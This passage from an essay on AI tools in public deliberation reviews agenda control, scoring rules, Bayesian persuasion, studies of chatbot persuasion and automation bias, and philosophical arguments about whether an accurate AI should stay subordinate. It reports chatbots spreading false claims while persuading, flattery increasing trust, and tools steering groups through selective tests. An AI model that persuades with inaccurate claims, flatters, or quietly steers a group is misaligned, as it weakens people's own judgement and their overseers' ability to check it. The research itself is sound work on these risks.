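With only one dimension, such as a single budget figure, the middle voter's ideal beats every other option and the problem disappears. With two or more, an unbeatable option exists only if the voters' ideal points balance in a special way, which rarely happens. A later paper, *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979), drops the assumption about distance and shows that the result still holds if people's preferences change smoothly from one option to the next and no two people have the same preferences in any region of the space. The result also covers cases like that of option d, where the group ends up with an option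 that everyone likes less than an available alternative.

The theorem shows that a path exists, but not that anybody could find it. To find it, a human chair would have to know everyone's preferences in detail and write a series of proposals that each beat the last. An AI tool that predicts rankings and drafts text can do both, which removes much of the practical difficulty. The Habermas Machine ends with a majority choice between an old statement and a revised one, and its developers note that the process could continue for more rounds. In principle, a group could approve every revision and finish with a text that it would have rejected at the start. There is no sign that this happened in the two rounds of the 2024 experiments.

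Even so, agenda control has limits. In models like McKelvey's, it is much easier to move a group towards the centre of its members' views than away from it, so plausible sequences of votes tend to end near the centre. With the Schulze method, members rank all the options at once, so there is no order of votes to control. In the example with three blocs, the result would be a tie, and the group would learn that it has no majority favourite. If participants can propose further options at any time, the person who sets the order loses some power, but whoever decides when to stop then has a lot of influence over the result.

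### The choice of scoring rule

Grossi's two rules for choosing a representative set of ideas can produce different sets even in a tiny case. For a participant who approves of n ideas in the set, the harmonic rule adds 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n points, while the coverage rule adds one point however large n is.

Suppose eight people approve of ideas 1 and 2, two people approve only of idea 3, and the screen has room for two ideas. If the screen shows ideas 1 and 2, each of the eight contributes 1 + 1/2 to the harmonic score, for a total of 12. If it shows ideas 1 and 3, each of the ten people contributes 1, for a total of 10. The harmonic rule therefore selects ideas 1 and 2. Coverage gives ideas 1 and 2 a score of 8 and ideas 1 and 3 a score of 10, so it selects a pair that includes idea 3.

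If the group then votes on the ideas on the screen, the choice of rule determines whether idea 3 is an option, so the operator can affect the result without changing anyone's opinion or altering a vote. The harmonic rule gives a minority like this one the second place only if it makes up more than a third of the group, while the coverage rule gives the place to a minority of even one person. In a group split nine to one, the one person would get half the screen. Which rule is fairer depends on whether the screen should reflect the balance of opinion or its range, and that political choice can easily be mistaken for a technical one.

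The rule that picks a single winner also affects the result. In simulations, Chooi and colleagues applied five voting rules to the same ballots and scored the winners by the proportional veto, where lower scores are better. On abortion, the rule built around the veto scored 0.001, the Schulze method 0.011, and plurality voting, in which each person names one favourite, 0.087. Plurality did worse than choosing a statement at random. The differences were much smaller on healthcare. The rules ranked in the same order on real ballots from a public collection of preference data, so this finding doesn't depend on the simulated voters.

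The choice of counting rule is easier to check than the other channels, because anyone with the ballots can recount them under a different rule. If all the reasonable rules give the same result, the choice between them did not matter. An operator who announces the rule before voting starts also gives up the chance to pick the rule that gives the result they prefer.

### Votes that nobody cast

The predictions that Remesh and the Habermas Machine rely on can be right about most people and still misrepresent the group. Suppose a tool guesses the votes of 100 people and gets 85 right. If the 15 errors are split evenly between the two sides, they nearly cancel out. But if the tool counts 13 supporters as opponents and only two opponents as supporters, its estimate of the group's support is 11 percentage points too low.

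Errors of this size do occur. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a much smaller open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict how nearly 11,000 Americans had voted in three presidential elections. The models received each person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. They predicted about 85% of individual votes correctly, but their estimates of some groups' vote shares were wrong by ten percentage points or more.

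Running the model several times and taking the most common answer did not help, because the model repeated the same mistakes. Telling it to be fair did not help either, and in one case doubled a group's error. Changing the information about each voter did make a difference. Removing education from the profiles reduced Claude's largest error for an education group by 64%. Removing gender reduced the largest error for a gender group by 42% with Claude and 22% with Llama. But removing race increased the average error for racial groups by over 40%. None of these changes made individual predictions less accurate, so an operator who checked only individual accuracy would not notice that the changes had shifted the result for whole groups.

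Deliberation tools usually have better information than this. The Habermas Machine predicts a person's rankings from an opinion they have just written on the same question, which should make it less dependent on stereotypes. But *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that its predictions may be worse for people who struggle to express their views or who write in non-standard English. People over 65 were also underrepresented in its training data. If the machine predicts these people's rankings wrongly, it may discard the drafts they would have liked before anyone sees them.

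Tessler and colleagues looked for one harmful effect by testing whether bias in the statements was correlated with changes in people's opinions, and found no statistical relationship. People also vote on the final four statements, which limits the damage from wrong predictions to the earlier selection. The developers suggest showing people the predictions about them and letting them correct mistakes. This would make the predictions more like votes, but checking dozens of predicted rankings might take as long as voting.

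### How true advice can mislead

All these channels involve omitting, changing or guessing something, but an adviser can also steer a decision while reporting everything it finds, by choosing what to investigate. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to carry out and must report the full outcome to a judge. The same mathematics applies to an adviser who tests proposals for a council.

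Suppose that 30 out of every 100 proposals are good. The council considers adopting a bad proposal as serious a mistake as rejecting a good one, so it adopts any proposal that is at least 50% likely to be good. The adviser wants the council to adopt as many as possible. Without a test, each proposal has only a 30% chance of being good, so the council adopts none. With a perfect test, it adopts the 30 good ones.

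The adviser can do better with a deliberately weak test, which passes every good proposal and passes each bad one with a probability of 3/7. Of the 70 bad proposals, 30 pass. In total 60 proposals pass, and half of them are good. A 50% chance that a proposal is good is just enough for the council, so it adopts all 60. The model assumes that the council adopts a proposal when adopting and rejecting look equally good, but a slightly stricter test would give almost the same result without that assumption.

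The adviser has doubled the number of adoptions without lying or hiding anything. The council knows how the test works and why the adviser chose it. Adopting what passes still makes sense, because the council has no other information. Yet the council gains nothing from the advice. If it had rejected all 100 proposals without a test, it would have been right about 70 of them. With the test, it correctly adopts 30 and correctly rejects 40, which is also 70.

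This works because the council approves a proposal once the evidence for it passes a threshold. The adviser loses nothing by making bad news conclusive, since the council would have rejected the proposal anyway, so the best strategy is to do that and make good news only just convincing enough for approval. An AI tool that assesses proposals makes similar choices when it selects which studies to search for, which effects to count and how much evidence a proposal needs to be called "promising". Even if the tool has no aim of its own, the outcome could be much the same if an operator tries several sets of instructions and keeps the one that gets the most proposals approved.

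The council already knows everything about the test, so telling it more doesn't solve the problem. Rival advisers help, because somebody who opposes the proposals has reason to run a stricter test on the 60 that passed and expose the 30 bad ones. The council also does better if it can commit to a higher standard. If it adopts only proposals with at least a 75% chance of being good, the adviser's best test passes 30 good ones and 10 bad ones, and the council is right 90 times out of 100.

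Kamenica and Gentzkow make strong assumptions. The adviser and the council agree on the initial 30%, and the adviser cannot conceal a test result. Real tools may omit findings, which gives them more influence over the council. But real councils also have other sources of information, which reduces the tool's influence.

### Why a group accepts what it could overrule

In theory, the participants could undo most of this by reading the original comments, writing other drafts or commissioning another test. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why people with the right to overrule an adviser often have good reason not to.

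In their model, a principal, such as a company's board, has formal authority over which project to carry out, and an agent, such as a manager, can recommend one. At first all the projects look alike, and at least one would be a disaster, so choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. Each side can put effort into finding out what the projects are worth. If the principal succeeds, she chooses her own favourite. If only the agent succeeds, he has actual authority, because he recommends his favourite and she accepts it. She accepts it because on average it is better for her than doing nothing.

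Suppose a council has a 20% chance of working out for itself which option is best, and its AI tool has a 90% chance. The council's own judgement decides 20% of cases, and the tool's recommendation decides 90% of the other 80%, or 72% of all cases. In the remaining 8%, nothing happens. Although the council always has the final say, the tool's recommendation decides the result more than three times as often as the council's own judgement does.

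A better tool also gives the council less reason to investigate. Let B be the value of the council's favourite option, and let a be the share of that value which it can expect from the tool's favourite. If p is the council's chance of finding out for itself and q is the tool's, the council can expect

pB + (1 − p)qaB

minus the cost of its own research. Working out the best option for itself is therefore worth (1 − qa)B more to the council than relying on the tool. Suppose a is 0.8. With a tool that succeeds half the time, doing its own research successfully gains the council 0.6B. With a tool that always succeeds, the gain is only 0.2B. Research costs the same as before, so a sensible council does less of it, and the tool's share of the decisions grows for two reasons at once. The same thing happens if the tool's recommendations move closer to what the council wants.

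That isn't necessarily bad for the council. If the tool's favourite is worth nearly as much to the council as the council's own favourite, accepting recommendations saves a lot of work and loses little. But the council can no longer easily tell whether this is still true. If *a* fell from 0.8 to 0.4 after a software update, the council would notice only by doing some of the research it has just cut back on.

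Aghion and Tirole list several things that increase a subordinate's actual authority, including overload, urgent deadlines and having many superiors. All three are common in public consultations, and having many superiors is especially relevant to large groups. When several superiors share the benefit of checking a subordinate's work, each has less reason to do it. If one of 1,000 participants spends an evening comparing an AI summary with the original comments, that person gives up the whole evening for a benefit shared by all 1,000. Having many participants makes AI advisory tools attractive, but it also makes each participant less likely to check them.

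The model was designed for human subordinates, and one of its main arguments for giving them authority does not apply to software. A manager who expects the board to overrule him may stop looking for good projects, so the board gains something by not overruling him. A tool that summarises comments does not lose motivation when people reject its summaries, so a council can overrule it as often as it likes without getting worse work. The main drawback for the council is the time it takes to learn enough to disagree.

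## How readily do people follow AI advice?

An AI tool's actual authority depends on how often people accept its output when they are free to reject it. Researchers have measured this with voters, essay writers, doctors and ordinary chatbot users.

People sometimes follow advice because they have weighed the adviser's arguments and found them convincing. At other times they defer, accepting the conclusion without judging the case for it. Deferring is often sensible, and most people do it with their doctor. In a group decision, though, a member who defers lets the adviser decide. A member who was convinced can explain the reasons to others and has some chance of spotting a bad one. Researchers can't distinguish deference from persuasion just by counting how many people changed their minds. They need a further comparison, such as advice given without reasons or advice they know to be wrong.

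### Chatbots that argue about politics

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 LLMs. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. On average, the chatbots moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36 to 42% of the original shift. Conversations were also 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, so an assistant that answers a panel member's questions may sway them more than a written briefing would.

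Opinions about famous politicians are harder to move. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments that Lin and colleagues ran before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of that increase lasted a month. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris version moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. By comparison, political advertising probably shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

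On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double digits. People may have had weaker opinions about psychedelics than about Trump. If so, the larger figure is a better guide for public consultations, which often ask about things most residents have never had to think about. Participants also knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out, so the effects didn't depend on hiding this intent.

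People were persuaded mostly by facts, or by claims that looked like facts. Hackenburg's team tried eight sets of instructions, and the most effective told the model to concentrate on evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, but two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. A small model can also be made very persuasive. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, write at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the one that a version of GPT-4o predicted would be most persuasive. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger commercial model.

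Chatbots tended to be less accurate when they were more persuasive. Overall, fact-checks rated 81% of their claims accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to focus on evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims probably weren't what changed people's minds, because a model told to make up evidence produced more falsehoods but was no more persuasive. They seem to be a by-product of making many claims. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more false claims in all three countries, even though every chatbot was told to stick to the facts.

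*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, they moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited AI's replies to human length and speed, AI did no better than the debaters, who by then had practised with a coaching tool for eight hours.

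Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. Whether they thought their partner had lied had almost no relation to the share of false claims, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. So more evidence changed more minds, but people took the evidence on trust. A citizen persuaded this way can give others reasons for the new opinion, but false claims would have persuaded that citizen about as well as true ones.

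After five to ten months, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was too small to detect. This decline limits what one conversation can do in a long campaign, but it does little to protect a panel that votes the same day it gets the advice.

A chatbot can also get people to act without changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 UK adults had conversations of about seven minutes with chatbots that promoted real petitions. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Persuasion raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. The versions that changed the most opinions did not win the most signatures. In the second study, the evidence-heavy approach was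 among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already agreed with the petition.

This means that a persuasive assistant could alter the result of a public consultation by getting more people on one side to respond. Researchers who looked only for changes of opinion would miss this effect. But both studies paid people to take part, and holding the public's attention for seven minutes would be much harder.

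### Writing with a biased assistant

Many people get AI advice as suggested words while they type. Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues tested whether these suggestions can change the writer's opinion. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, they report two experiments with 2,582 people, some of whom wrote about a public issue with an autocomplete tool that favoured one side. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote.

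In a survey after the task, people who had used a biased AI autocomplete tool gave opinions nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who had accepted none of the suggested words. Most participants didn't notice that the suggestions were biased or that they had been influenced.

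People who read the suggestions as ordinary text shifted their views less than people who saw the same suggestions while writing, so good arguments can't explain the whole effect. Part of the influence seems to come from writing an essay that includes the AI's viewpoint and then treating that viewpoint as one's own. This also differs from deference, because people can't decide to trust an adviser they haven't noticed.

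Warnings made no difference, either before or after the task. This is a problem for operators who hope to deal with bias by disclosing it, because someone who knows that a tool is biased still has to work out which of their own thoughts it has affected.

In a deliberation, writing assistance comes before every other step. If 1,000 residents used the same slanted assistant to write their opinions, and a perfectly fair summariser then reported what they wrote, the summary would be accurate but the result would still lean towards the assistant's position. Checking the summary against the original comments would not reveal the slant. Elena Pro, who co-wrote an article on AI and political autonomy, makes a similar point in *LSE uuring*, a report by the Estonian public broadcaster ERR. She argues that if citizens cannot tell where their own reasoning ends and a system's influence begins, it changes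 what it means for an institution to represent the people's will.

### Wrong advice to doctors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output and discount evidence against it. Medicine offers cleaner tests of it than politics because researchers usually know the right answer and can plant wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced ones fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. An error rate of 12 in 40 is high for a medical product, so the experiment is better evidence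 of how people treat a trusted adviser than of what happens in hospitals.

Laypeople defer to an AI's answer even when it gives no reasons as well. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, saw an AI's answer without an explanation, and could then change their own. They changed it in 32.7% of the trials where the AI disagreed with them and 0.3% of those where it agreed.

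Training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. These doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others, after adjustment. If the errors didn't affect their scores on the other three cases, the gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Part of that gap may come from lacking good advice rather than from being misled, because the comparison group had good advice on every case and nobody worked without AI.

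In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The doctors then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one.

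The sources had a large influence on when doctors changed their minds:

| Doctor's view of the AI's sources | AI right, doctor wrong: doctor switched to the AI's answer | AI wrong, doctor right: doctor gave up the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to showing whether people follow AI advice because of the reasons given or simply defer to it. The doctors looked at the evidence and were much more sceptical when it seemed weak, whereas blind deference would have led them to follow wrong advice as often as right advice, whatever they thought of the sources. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, most of them gave up a right one. The numbers are small, and doctors who already found the AI's answer plausible may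 have judged its sources more generously. Even so, references clearly can't by themselves protect users of a tool such as KnowMore, Camden's question-answering assistant, from wrong answers. They let people check an answer, but they also make a wrong answer more convincing to anyone who checks quickly.

A more specific kind of warning has worked better than general ones. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with the help of ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained serious errors in three of them. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was in general, plus a traffic light for each case that combined the ratings of three other LLMs. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half. The traffic light showed them which advice to doubt, whereas the warnings about autocomplete were only general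 reminders to be careful. But the light was itself AI advice, and the doctors' scores would look much the same whether they thought harder about the cases with a red light or just deferred to the light instead of to ChatGPT.

### Good advice that people ignore

People also reject good advice from software, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors who were wrong kept their answer in 36% of the cases where the AI was right. That share rose to 66% when they saw no support in the AI's sources. The participants who judged faces kept their own answer about two-thirds of the time when the AI disagreed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well on its own.

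Evidence from real clinics also suggests that doctors don't simply copy AI advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes on patients who had used a chatbot before the appointment with notes on patients who had not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart. The researchers found no significant differences in diagnosis, test orders or treatment plans, and concluded that the doctors had not directly adopted the chatbot's assessments. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly suggested what the doctors would have written anyway, so the trial is weaker evidence of how doctors would respond to wrong advice.

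Averaging these results into one rate at which people obey AI would be a mistake, because the same doctors who kept too many wrong answers also gave up too many right ones. People are more likely to follow a system when they trust it more than their own judgement, according to research reviewed in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology. That is a concern for citizens' panels, whose members are usually new to the subject. Aghion and Tirole expected time pressure to strengthen an adviser's actual authority, but its effects have been less consistent and seem to depend on the task.

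### Deference in ordinary conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied everyday use of AI rather than situations chosen by researchers, as in experiments. They used Anthropic's own models to screen and classify 1.5 million conversations that the public had with its chatbot, Claude, during a week in December 2025. They looked for what they call situational disempowerment, which occurs when someone has false beliefs about their situation, makes value judgements that aren't truly their own, or acts against their own values.

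In one of their hypothetical examples, which resembles a public consultation, a person wants to protect a forest from development but is short of time, so they ask an AI to write their public comment. The comment fails to express what they think. Although they could have written a better one and haven't changed their mind about the forest, they have lost some of their say in the decision.

Under this definition, neither deference nor the loss of a skill is harmful in itself. Someone who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars is no less able to see the world accurately or act on their values. The loss matters when a person needs the skill to do either of those things. For example, a council that relies on AI summaries needs staff who can read the original comments and notice what a summary leaves out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that automation bias undermines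 competence because it discourages people from reasoning and checking for themselves. If the council's staff lose their skill this way, they will find it harder to resume checking later, even if they have the time.

About one conversation in 1,300 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's picture of reality, and the other two kinds of severe risk were less common still. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about society and culture, but in under 1% of those about software. Signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting sending a message that Claude had written, were rarer, at 0.048% of conversations for distorted beliefs and 0.018% for distorted actions. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

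Some users in the study did simply defer to Claude. They repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and apparently sent its wording with little or no change. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe risk. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a related experiment, published in Science in March 2026, in which people trusted chatbots more when the chatbots flattered them and often described those chatbots as objective. An operator who chooses a tool by its satisfaction scores may therefore end up with one that users rely on instead of thinking for themselves.

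### Advice to a whole group

Nearly all this evidence concerns people who got advice on their own. In a group, one member may catch an error that the others miss, or everyone may assume that somebody else has checked. The few experiments with groups don't show which is more common.

In Parisi and colleagues' experiment, AI facilitators shifted how groups divided money between charities, even though the groups made their own decisions. Evidence on the Habermas Machine is more reassuring. Tessler and colleagues found no link between slant in its statements and changes in participants' opinions, and participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

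Participants' reports that they felt no pressure are weak evidence, because most users of the biased writing assistant didn't notice its influence. The absence of a link between slant and opinion change is stronger evidence, because it doesn't rely on what people noticed. But the machine's task was to find common ground, and it wasn't instructed to persuade anyone, so we can't infer from its results what would happen if an operator told it to steer the group. Unlike the medical trials, neither experiment included deliberately wrong advice, so neither can distinguish members who were convinced from members who went along.

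### Whether human oversight works

Governments often respond to such risks by requiring a person to check what an algorithm recommends. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that people mostly cannot do this checking. The requirement then does harm of its own, because officials can defend a flawed system by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the front-line worker who approved the recommendation gets the blame rather than the people who chose the system.

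The medical trials support the first part of the argument. The doctors were checking advice in their own field and were free to reject it, and those in the Pakistani trial had recently been trained to check such advice. They still missed many errors. A council officer who reviews a summary of 2,000 comments has a harder job, because there is no answer key and the most important mistake may be an omission.

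By contrast, the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study did better with AI than without it, and they rejected wrong advice 65% of the time when their own answer had been right. Oversight at that rate is useful, but it isn't a guarantee. The traffic-light trial suggests that the rate can improve when people know where to look. The evidence supports the claim that a human check can't be assumed to work until somebody has tested it on the task in question, but not the broader claim that human oversight fails.

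The trials did not test whether a human signature makes people trust a bad system more. But operators might be tempted to treat the check as a formality, because careful checking takes up much of the time the software is meant to save, as it did in Camden. An operator could have someone skim and approve the output, and the published report could still truthfully say that a member of staff had reviewed the analysis.

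## Should a tool stay subordinate even when its judgement is better?

Most of the reasons given so far for keeping AI tools subordinate have been about errors, such as summaries losing minority views and people accepting wrong advice. Developers may fix some of these faults. If a tool became accurate and unbiased, would there still be a reason to deny it authority?

Whether a tool should stay subordinate depends on what it is accurate about. It might be better than people at judging facts, such as how many care-home places a borough will need in ten years. It might be better at judging what the borough should do about that need, which also takes moral judgement. Or it might seem better than a vote at showing what the residents want.

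It may be impossible to determine accurately what the residents want. Revel and Pénigaud argue that the answer depends on how one asks and counts. If so, even a perfect tool could only report the result under each method. They also think it is dangerous to claim to have found the people's true will, because opponents then seem to be resisting something they want themselves, which makes them easier to silence.

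The harder cases are tools that judge facts better than people do, or judge better what people ought to do.

### Six democratic values

Lazar and Manuali name six values that democracy serves. The first three matter for their own sake, and the others mainly for what they achieve. The last column of the table below lists what would happen to each value if an accurate AI tool had the final say.

| Value | What it means | If an accurate tool had the final say |
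|---|---|---|
| Equality | Everyone has an equal say in the procedure that ultimately controls political power | People would be equal to one another, but none of them would control the result |
| Authorisation | People give others the right to act for them and hold them to account | Lost, unless people could overrule or remove the tool |
| Participation | People can exercise civic virtue by taking part | Mostly lost, since people would only supply information |
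| Conciliation | People with opposed interests can live together and accept defeats | Depends on whether losers would accept a result they cannot check |
| Transformation | People's views change as they engage with one another | Lost if people explained their views only to the tool |
| Collective intelligence | Decisions draw on what many people know | Better decisions, as long as people kept supplying what they know |

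Lazar and Manuali put the most weight on conciliation. They argue that people in a real political dispute have conflicting interests, so somebody has to lose, and the losers need a reason to accept a result they don't like. A majority vote gives them one because anybody can follow the procedure and see who lost, although this reason is weaker for a group that loses every time. An LLM's verdict gives them no such reason, because nobody can trace how the model got from people's views to the result, and running it again may produce a different one. Nor can anybody guarantee that an outsider hasn't tampered with it, and people have more reason to try when the stakes are higher. They conclude that a procedure for settling disputes has to be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge. They think LLMs cannot meet these conditions now and arguably never will.

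This argument applies even to a tool that makes no mistakes, because its accuracy gives the losers no reason to accept defeat if they can't tell that it is accurate. An operator might fix part of the problem by making a model always give the same output for the same input, which would bring it closer to the replicable algorithms that Grossi prefers. But the losers could rerun the model and still not know why they lost.

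Lazar and Manuali are also unimpressed by experiments in which participants liked what AI mediators wrote. Those participants, like jurors, were calmly discussing matters that mostly didn't affect them, and almost any procedure would look good under such conditions, including ordinary representative democracy. The Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders had far more at stake, but they were also unusually willing to look for agreement.

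Lazar and Manuali welcome LLMs in informal public debate, including AI-supported forums where citizens find out what others think, provided that the forums don't claim to settle anything. Their argument supports treating informal debate differently from formal procedures, because nobody has to accept defeat in an informal debate. A citizen who dislikes a chatbot's summary of a housing plan can ignore it and read something else. However, the persuasion experiments suggest that a chatbot could change enough opinions before a vote to affect the result. Keeping LLMs out of the formal procedure protects the counting of votes but not the process by which people form the views they vote on.

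### Informing and binding

Revel and Pénigaud reach a similar conclusion, starting from Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), in which a computer called Multivac interviews a single "voter of the year" and then decides who should govern. They consider whether an AI system should replace voting if it could capture people's preferences in more detail than a ballot can. They think such a system could help a community understand itself, as a compass helps a traveller, but they give four reasons why its output should not be binding.

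One reason to keep a tool subordinate is interpretability. People can consent to a way of allocating power only if they understand it and can see that everyone else does too. Voting meets this condition because voters decide how to express their preference as a ballot, and each ballot counts once. An LLM's output instead depends on how much weight the model gives each sentence. An operator could ask the model to trace its result back to people's comments, but models can generate plausible explanations that are false.

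Another reason to keep a tool subordinate is that the people in a group should have equal control over its decisions. An operator may instruct a model to treat all comments equally, but nobody can verify that it has.

Accountability is another problem. Citizens need to know an institution's position and be able to hold it to that position, but an LLM can generate a justification for almost any choice. Revel and Pénigaud admit that people also make up reasons after the fact. But officials can be held liable for what they do, and they are supposed to care about their principles.

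The complaint about consistency concerns the models of early 2025, and later ones may be more consistent. Liability is a more lasting problem, though the tool itself may not need to be liable. A council could be responsible for its software, as a hospital is for its scanners. The liability objection is therefore strongest against a tool for which no identifiable person is responsible.

Their last reason, the risk of blind deference, is unusual because it gets stronger as the tool improves. People normally give leaders conditional authority and take it away when they do badly. If everyone believed a tool was wiser than any human, nobody would feel qualified to say it had gone wrong, so its authority would in practice become unconditional. People can judge surgeons by their results without being able to operate, so this danger is greatest where nobody can independently check the tool's results.

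### Knowing best and being in charge

A tool would have no right to rule even if everyone could see that its judgement was better, according to an argument by the philosopher David Estlund. He made it in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan in the online magazine Cato Unbound about whether better-educated voters should have more power. The fallacy is to move from "I'm right about what the law should be" to "Therefore I should rule." If being right were enough, the truth of Catholicism would give Catholics the right to rule everyone else. Estlund thinks this reasoning is no better when the people who claim to know best are economists.

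He proposes that expertise can justify political authority only if the claim to expertise is acceptable to a wide range of people whose views are neither crazy nor vicious, even if many of those views are wrong. He thinks educated voters' claim to expertise fails this test, even after researchers correct for the effects of race, class, gender and religion, because reasonable people could still suspect that education comes with some other bias that nobody has thought to measure.

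The same reasoning applies to an AI tool that has passed every known test for bias. A religious resident might suspect that its training favoured secular values in a way the tests didn't cover. On Estlund's view, this suspicion matters as long as it is reasonable, even if it is wrong.

Caplan was not persuaded, and replied on Cato Unbound (2006) that "because I know best" is a much better answer to the question of who should be boss than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that defending democracy by appeal to general acceptability was close to circular. Estlund had conceded in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities boss people too and that some bosses can be legitimate.

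Caplan's charge of circularity has some force, since the result of Estlund's test depends heavily on who counts as reasonable. In *Estlund on Epistocracy*, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that the test doesn't block every argument for epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. It might not block every AI tool either. If all reasonable residents could accept that a tool predicts floods better than anyone else, its claim to expertise about floods would pass. The test is much harder to pass for a tool that decides whose street to protect first.

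### The case for obeying a better judge

The philosopher Joseph Raz offers an answer to Estlund's question about what makes someone boss. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, broadly, is that the authority provides a service. *The Service Conception* sets out his "normal justification thesis", under which an authority meets the main condition for legitimacy if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by trying to work things out for themselves.

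The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, as a doctor's diagnosis does, from practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. Raz thinks a practical authority's directives replace some of a person's other reasons rather than adding to them. If a manager assigns a task, for instance, the employee should stop asking whether a different task would be more efficient, but may still object that the work is dangerous.

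Giving up one's own judgement can make sense when a tool's judgement is better. Suppose a council has to make 100 yes-or-no decisions. On its own it would get 70 right, while its AI tool would get 90 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, they will disagree on 34 decisions, and the tool will be right on 27 of them. Unless the council can identify the other seven, it will probably make things worse each time it overrules the tool. Residents will have to live with those mistakes, and some might reasonably ask why the council's right to decide should matter more than getting the decision right.

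The council can sometimes spot a bad recommendation. *Preemptive Authority* discusses the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's objection that people who let an expert's judgement replace all their own reasons have no grounds left for rejecting an outrageous claim. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) proposes a "total evidence" account, in which people weigh an AI system's judgement together with everything else they know. A council that did this would usually follow a tool with a good record, but could still reject a recommendation to close every library.

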